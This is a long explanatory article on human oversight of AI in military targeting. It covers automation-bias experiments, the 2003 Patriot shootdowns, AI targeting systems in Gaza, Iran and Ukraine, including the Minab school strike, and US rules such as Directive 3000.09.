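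In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to settle the question, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

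Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI. It is based on 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Undue distrust can still be deadly. According to the researchers, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the plane down.

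The cadets had two advantages that a targeting officer may lack. They could see the aircraft, and they committed to an answer before getting any advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that removed the first advantage. The 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its mark. They answered from memory which it was, a humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, close to chance. Those who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards than before. The researchers didn't mean the task to imitate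 real targeting, but it shows how much people defer to advice when they have nothing else to rely on.

Professionals with the evidence in front of them can also accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. So the 20 percent in the invented example is not far-fetched, though the researchers began with correct suggestions to build misplaced trust.

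Other results are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, while 477 readings went from wrong to right. But most of the assisted readings involved no AI error to catch, so they provide little evidence about c. An experiment on approving military strikes, which one of its researchers describes for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when relying on human intelligence officers than on a decision-support system, but the difference disappeared when they had more detailed information. The researcher stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

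People defer to human advisers as well as to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot adviser or a human one. The cadets then faced a choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. When advised to minimise total deaths, 49 percent of those with the robot and 48 percent of those with the human changed their judgement.

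No single value of c fits all these people and tasks. It seems to rise when reviewers have evidence they can judge for themselves and experience in judging it. Better software may lower it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. If an upgrade halves e from 10 to 5 percent, but the reviewer relaxes and c drops from 60 to 20 percent, 40 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong but still approved, both before and after the upgrade.

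### The Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews supervised Patriot air-defence batteries in an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In March 2003 a battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had failed, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and the Patriot classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. Two days after the shootdown, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, SpaceNews reported.

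After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Then radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it. The pilot died. Commanders had added a human decision, but the person making it either did not know or did not remember what the order would set off.

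The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) blamed poor friend-or-foe identification, weak links between air-defence systems, and an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks, with operators "trained to trust the system's software". The actual campaign involved nine enemy ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. When missiles are so rare compared with friendly flights, even an accurate classifier can produce a large share of false alarms. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so e, the share of alarms that are false, would be 31 percent. In an attack by 900 missiles, the same four false alarms would make e less than half a percent. Trusting the software would therefore have been sensible in the heavy attacks the designers expected, but it was dangerous in this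 campaign.

The automation also worked as the Army intended. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Hawley accepts that people cannot approve each shot in a large missile attack, but he objects that the Army cut crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. He argues that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He had described the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper.

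An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, which was hardly practical against ballistic missiles that arrive within minutes. The Army later added oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

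### Green's objection

Legal scholars usually respond to risky algorithms by proposing that a person make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that require human oversight, on matters from bail to child welfare. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably perform the oversight these documents expect of them. If so, the requirement gives the public false reassurance, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt software that nobody would accept on its own. It also lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the low-level employee who clicked "approve".

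In the opening example, a ministry could truthfully announce that a human had approved every target, even though the review had stopped only 20 of the 100 errors. Someone who would have rejected software with a 10 percent error rate might accept it after hearing this announcement. Later research on civilian decisions supports Green's doubts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab's account of the study (2025) adds that a fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the professionals' own prejudices.

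Green wants an agency to justify the software in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. A defence ministry would object that it cannot publish how its targeting software works. It could still show test results to a parliamentary committee with security clearance, though the public would then have to trust the committee.

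Defenders of human review reply that Green's evidence counts only against bad review. An article in The Parliament Magazine points out that child-welfare experts in Britain have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and it calls for mandatory tests of oversight under the EU's AI Act. Both positions would make an agency prove that its reviewers catch errors, and they differ mainly on how often an agency could do so. The range of results in the experiments suggests that some could, but Green is right that a reviewer's signature alone does not prove that the review was effective.

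### Repairing the review

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they must record their own decision before seeing its recommendation. However, people rate interfaces that require this less favourably than easier ones, according to research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), and an army under pressure to act quickly would be tempted to switch the feature off. Explanations of the AI's answer help when checking it is easy compared with doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance.

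Some evidence supports warnings and training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a fictitious medical diagnosis task in which warnings reduced how much participants adopted an AI's bias. The West Point results are consistent with the idea that military education helps, but attendance wasn't randomly assigned, so the cadets' advantage could come from selection. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice, which would also suit targeting crews. Hawley likewise argues for practice on hard cases instead of rote drills.

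An audit with planted errors would measure c directly. An inspector slips known mistakes into the stream of proposals, blocks any order to act on them and counts how many the reviewer rejects. Airports already do something similar with X-ray software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into scans of passengers' luggage. In targeting, such an audit is only a proposal. If a reviewer caught 10 of 50 planted errors, the inspector could say with 95 percent confidence that c lay between about 11 and 33 percent, which would rule out the claim that she catches most errors. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or she would learn to spot them.

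Another proposed remedy, a cap on volume, would preserve the time that all the other remedies need. At five minutes each, one reviewer could examine about 67 proposals in the five and a half hours that she spent on 1,000. With c at 90 percent, she would approve fewer than one wrong target on average. But she would leave 933 proposals unexamined, about 840 of them correct. A commander under attack would see those 840 as enemy launchers still able to fire, and would ask for more reviewers or a higher cap.

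## AI in targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

An army that wants to hit more targets than its reviewers can examine may spend less time reviewing each one. Israeli intelligence officers say their army did this in Gaza in the autumn of 2023. In Iran, a campaign that relied on targeting software similar to that used in Gaza hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. In Ukraine, both sides have drones that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact with them.

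### Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

The war in Gaza began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The best-known account of Israel's use of AI in the war is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call. Its sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the targeting software.

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, based on traits they shared with known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise the score. People who scored above a threshold counted as suspected militants, and there were as many as 37,000 of them in the first weeks of the war.

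About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of these suspects by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to the armed groups. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. If the same error rate held across the whole list, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The officers said those wrongly marked included police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

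The 10 percent error rate applies only to the threshold that the staff tested. The officers said that commanders kept asking for more targets and that the threshold was lowered to supply them. A lower threshold includes people who resemble militants less, so the share of mistakes probably rose. The rate also depends on who counts as a member. One source said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted them as correct.

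Officers did not have to examine why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked, but not a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name.

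Even a correct identification could lead to many civilian deaths. According to The Conversation, a companion system called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when marked people returned home, often to their families. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. People set that limit, so better software would not have changed it. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the 7 October attack but said its forces followed the law.

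The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. An earlier +972 report, cited by The Conversation, described it as generating targets "almost automatically". The army has confirmed more about this system than about Lavender. In November 2023 the army wrote on its website that the Gospel helped it produce targets quickly, and that it aimed for the machine's recommendations to match an analyst's identification. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, had said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

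The army denied Abraham's account of Lavender. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, who described software that finds new suspects by comparing them with known ones.

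Verification is harder to judge. The army cited what its directives require, while the officers described what people did under pressure, so both statements could be accurate. The accounts of six insiders are good evidence that the hurried routine existed, but they can't show how many units followed it or for how long.

In February 2025, another Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about a mistake he had caught by reading a document in the files of several people. The document, a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, was the only incriminating item in those files, and it turned out to list at least 1,000 students taking an exam. A 20-second check of the target's sex would not have required him to read it.

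No one can calculate Lavender's error rate from the death toll. In August 2025, the Guardian and the two Israeli publications reported that a classified army database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army disputed the figures. Even if they are right, the remaining deaths include people the army misidentified, people who died beside a correctly identified target, and any fighters the database missed.

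### Iran: Maven and a language model

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign in Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace was at least one target every 86 seconds on average. This doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target, because many people can work at once. Four reviewers on duty at all times could have spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets that day. The US military had enough people with access to the Maven software, which more than 100,000 personnel were using by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

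Klare reported that senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. Admiral Cooper insists that people make the final decisions. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, Brian Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supporting" a strike could mean anything from proposing the target to showing the aircraft's position on a map.

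Press accounts give more detail about Maven's language model, Claude, whose developer was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its military use. Air Force Times reported that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, and that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets that day, which is suspiciously close to the number of targets hit. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as one part of a much larger system, so a target that Maven proposed may not have come from Claude.

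If Claude did draft the legal justifications, lawyers needed to check them against another source, because a paragraph based on a record ten years out of date can read just as fluently as one based on a current record.

Faster targeting did not produce the quick success in the war with Iran that might have justified a shorter review. Nearly nine months in, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The usual argument for accepting such risks is that speed wins wars, and one war can't show that faster targeting never helps.

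### The school in Minab

At about 11:20 on the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers were sending the children home because the war had begun. Airwars (2026) identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Weapons experts recognised the remains of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States, among the parties to the war, is known to possess.

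The American government has officially admitted little. In May, Cooper told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American strike and called the site an active base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, but he did not accept responsibility. President Trump first suggested Iran was to blame, and in June he said that "nobody" had purposely attacked the school. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published them or announced a date for doing so.

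The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a wall separated them by about 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the military's investigation, that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, also reported a probable intelligence error. Sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

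The correct information was easy to find. Satellite images showed painted walls and playground markings, and the school's website had photographs of its pupils. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but the analyst's note got lost because the military's systems were not linked.

Bloomberg published the most specific account of Maven's part in the Minab strike, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays its findings. Military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, which sounds like automation bias. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed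 targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. How long the approving officer looked at the file is not public.

Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds from the same investigation that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. The headline is overstated, because the article lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside reliance on AI.

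In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. That account is compatible with Bloomberg's. People failed to correct the bad record, Maven turned it into a recommendation and, as far as anyone has reported, a person approved the strike.

On the public evidence, Maven probably helped put the school on the target list, but nobody has established that AI caused the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but moved it into decisions so fast that there were fewer chances to verify it. The drop from hours to minutes supports this inference, though slower staff might also have missed the analyst's note. In 1999, American planners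 relying on outdated maps and databases bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, with no AI involved. Lawfare cites a 2021 American strike in Afghanistan that killed ten misidentified civilians, and blames the Defense Department's practices more than the presence of AI.

Software might even have prevented the strike by comparing every proposed target with recent satellite images and lists of schools before an officer saw it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. After the strike, though, it added a function to Maven that re-reviews intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Staff who assumed that Maven already checked for stale intelligence were relying on a safeguard that did not exist, although this doesn't prove that its absence caused the deaths.

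The legal findings so far do not depend on AI. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission said American forces had failed to update their targeting databases or confirm that the building was a military objective, and had acted recklessly, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

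### Ukraine: finishing an attack without a radio link

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In Ukraine, however, jamming is the main pressure to automate.

The pilot of a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge, steers it by watching video from its camera. Commands travel to the drone by radio, and the video comes back the same way. A jammer drowns out the commands by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so at the drone:

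noise ÷ command signal = (J ÷ T) × (t ÷ j)²

J and T are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and j and t are their distances from the drone. Suppose an armoured vehicle carries a jammer ten times as powerful as the transmitter of a pilot 5 km away. When the drone is 1 km from the vehicle, and so 4 km from the pilot, the noise is 160 times as strong as the commands. At 100 metres it is about 24,000 times as strong. Radios that hop between frequencies can tolerate a good deal of noise, but the noise keeps growing relative to the commands as the drone approaches. A drone that dives behind trees or a hill may also lose the pilot's signal even without a jammer.

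Both armies have responded partly by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers cannot affect it, and the pilot keeps control until impact. But the spool adds weight, and the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Terminal guidance instead leaves the last part of the flight to software. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The drone's computer stores the vehicle's appearance, looks for the best match in each new frame and steers towards it. If the link fails, the drone flies on and nobody can call it off. At 100 km/h, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time, the software may switch to a similar vehicle if smoke hides the first one, or the crew may climb out with their hands up.

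Armies accept these risks because so many piloted drones miss. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Outsiders can't easily check these rates, since armies release footage of hits far more readily than footage of misses. If the rates are roughly right, guidance can greatly reduce the cost of each hit. With a 500-dollar drone and a hit rate of 15 percent, each hit costs about 3,300 dollars. Raising the hit rate to 75 percent lowers that cost as long as guidance adds less than 2,000 dollars to the price of each drone.

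Both sides use terminal guidance, but the most reliable public figures cover orders from before 2026 and do not measure how many attacks end without a link to the operator. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract worth about 50 million dollars, or roughly 1,500 dollars a kit. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, so these kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. The true share of drones with terminal guidance was higher because other companies also make guidance modules.

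Some drones reportedly choose their targets as well. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had, on a small scale, carried out attacks without human oversight. Ukraine's military intelligence wrote in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U, which contains a foreign-made computer, could search for and select targets by itself. Saker was describing a product it sells, and military intelligence was describing an enemy's weapon. Their accounts make it likely that both sides have tried such attacks, but not that the attacks are common.

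A working link does not protect civilians if the pilot wants to kill them. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity in Kherson province, where drone operators watched civilians through cameras before attacking them. Jamming helped protect civilians there by cutting the link, and terminal guidance would weaken that protection.

### What a rule on fully autonomous weapons would cover

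When Abraham's investigation appeared, Fortune (2024) observed that warnings about AI in war had focused on autonomous weapons. A rule covering only those weapons would apply to few of the AI systems used in these three wars.

| System | How a specific target is chosen | Last human check | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | Software marks a person, an officer approves | Before the bombing | No |
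| The Gospel | Software proposes a building, an officer approves | Before the bombing | No |
| Maven | Software proposes and ranks, an officer approves | Before the launch | No |
| Fibre-optic drone | Pilot chooses | Until impact | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Pilot chooses | Until the link fails | Probably not |
| Drone that searches by itself, as reports describe the V2U | Software chooses | At launch, if there is no link | Yes |

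The rule would not cover the software used in Gaza and Iran because humans gave formal approval, even where their review lasted 20 seconds or relied on a record about ten years out of date. If the rule were extended to decision support, it would be hard to define which software it covers. Israel calls Lavender a database, and a treaty on military databases would cover much of the software in any headquarters.

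States could avoid this problem by regulating the target file, whichever program produced it. Each file would need a recent image, a second, independent source and the name of the person who compared the two. The Minab file would not have met these requirements, nor would the file for a Lavender target whose sex was the only thing an officer had checked. Hudson proposes a pause, an independent audit and a public account whenever a strike causes grave civilian harm.

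Governments that oppose new rules can correctly point out that the law already requires attackers to verify their targets. They can add that the UN mission needed no AI treaty to reach its finding on Minab. But the mission reported more than six months after the children died, whereas noticing that an image was missing from the file could have stopped the strike before launch.

With drones, the rule would depend on who chose the target. It seems reasonable to leave a drone outside a ban if a pilot has identified the target and software controls only the final seconds. Such terminal guidance resembles a fire-and-forget missile, which the Pentagon counts as having a human in the loop, and an artillery crew can't recall a shell either. This limit would be hard to enforce, because a software update could let the drone choose its own targets, and an inspector examining a captured drone might find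 the same camera and processor in either version.

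## Rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. In 2026 President Trump ordered another rewrite, a Senate committee tried to put much of the directive into law, and a UN conference failed to start treaty negotiations.

### A munition goes through Directive 3000.09

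Before the US Army could develop the munition that hunts air-defence radars, officials would have to establish whether it is covered by the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided ones. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to rule out software such as Maven. The radar-hunting munition carries a warhead and steers itself, so the directive applies.

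The officials then have to decide whether the munition is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 revision. A munition that homes in on one radar picked out by an officer is semi-autonomous, while one sent to look for any radar of a certain type is autonomous.

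Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons too:

- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some forms of electronic attack.

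The Patriot appears to fit the exemption for defending bases. Its auto-fire mode makes it autonomous, but a crew supervises it, and it fires at missiles and aircraft. The directive treats an aircraft as an object even when people are inside, as they were in the two allied jets that Patriots destroyed in 2003. An exempt weapon still needs testing and legal review. Scharre points out that the 2023 revision widened the exemptions. The old text required people to be located with a supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The revision dropped that requirement for weapons that defend a base over a network.

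The radar-hunting munition is used to attack rather than defend, so it needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The munition must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. At this stage the officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

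In the second review, before the Army fields the munition, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place, and the reviewers check results instead of plans. They look for realistic tests against an enemy who reacts, operators who understand the weapon's limits, a clear way to switch functions off, and software that engineers can correct quickly. The approval covers only what the reviewers examined, so if the Army later substantially changes the algorithms or the list of targets, it has to go through both reviews again.

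In the earlier example, limiting the weapon's operating time and area reduced the risk to civilian objects far more easily than improving its software did. The directive requires such limits, and Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without them. But the directive sets no maximum duration or area, and it asks only that developers reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The officials could approve a six-hour mission over a town if the testing and legal reviews satisfied them.

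The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, the senior officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to notify it of each waiver and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

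### Why the directive doesn't require a human in the loop

The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that judgment here requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The person doesn't have to approve each shot. An officer who checks the shipping and sends the munition over open sea for 20 minutes has exercised judgment about how, when, where and why to use it, although she will never see the radar it hits. American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous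 weapons, although some news reports have suggested that it does.

This is close to Roorda's view that commanders can exercise enough control before the launch. The directive is better than a rule that only requires someone to press a button, because it also requires training, realistic tests and an interface that operators can understand. Its weakness is that the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. An officer who sent the munition over a town could also say she had exercised judgment, and the phrase alone would not prove her wrong.

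The directive binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in American drone operations abroad, or to law enforcement and border control. The Pentagon can also change it without Congress's consent. The secretary only has to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain the reasons.

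### Washington in 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. In July *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

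The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Liang links the senators' interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, who receive enough data to monitor the system;
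- a way to intervene or end an operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate provision bars autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records and the repository are probably the most useful additions. The US military has not always been able to tell whether AI played a part in a strike, but it could if it had a log of how the software selected each target. If crews had reported near misses honestly, a record of them could have alerted commanders to the Patriot's faults before anyone died. The provisions cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to software that proposes targets, which the directive leaves out.

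It is harder to require supervision of a weapon that has lost its radio link. If the law demanded that an operator be able to intervene at every moment, it would rule out many of the weapons that armies are building to get around jamming, but if a timer that ends the mission were enough, the law would add little to the directive. The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and calls for a new robotics command. It also requires the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the systems work against a real enemy, though the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

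The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the decisions to the department. In early December neither version had become law, and Aviation Week reported in *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) that the chambers still had differences to settle.

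Meanwhile the Pentagon has been preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operational capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo notes that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

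The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. If many of them can choose their own targets, the same few officials will have many more weapons to review, and the waiver will become more tempting.

### Four definitions of the same weapon

China and Russia have both given the UN experts definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon that are much narrower than the Pentagon's. China's position paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. In 2022 China used the same list to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which it wanted states to prohibit. It called other autonomous weapons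 acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. China can therefore support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons as it defines them and still build munitions that find and attack targets by themselves, as long as a person can stop them.

Russia's submissions define autonomous weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed systems, other than ordnance, that carry out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for ordnance could cover munitions that circle and search for targets, which are among the autonomous weapons armies are most likely to use. A robot vehicle would also fall outside the definition if an operator took any part in its mission.

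The UN experts chose a broader description in September 2026. Before they adopted it, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained his reading of it in a transcribed UN session. Under that reading, whether a system is covered depends on what it can do. The experts had rejected wording based on its designed purpose or primary function. If the people planning an attack pick a particular formation, they have chosen the targets, but if they name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction.

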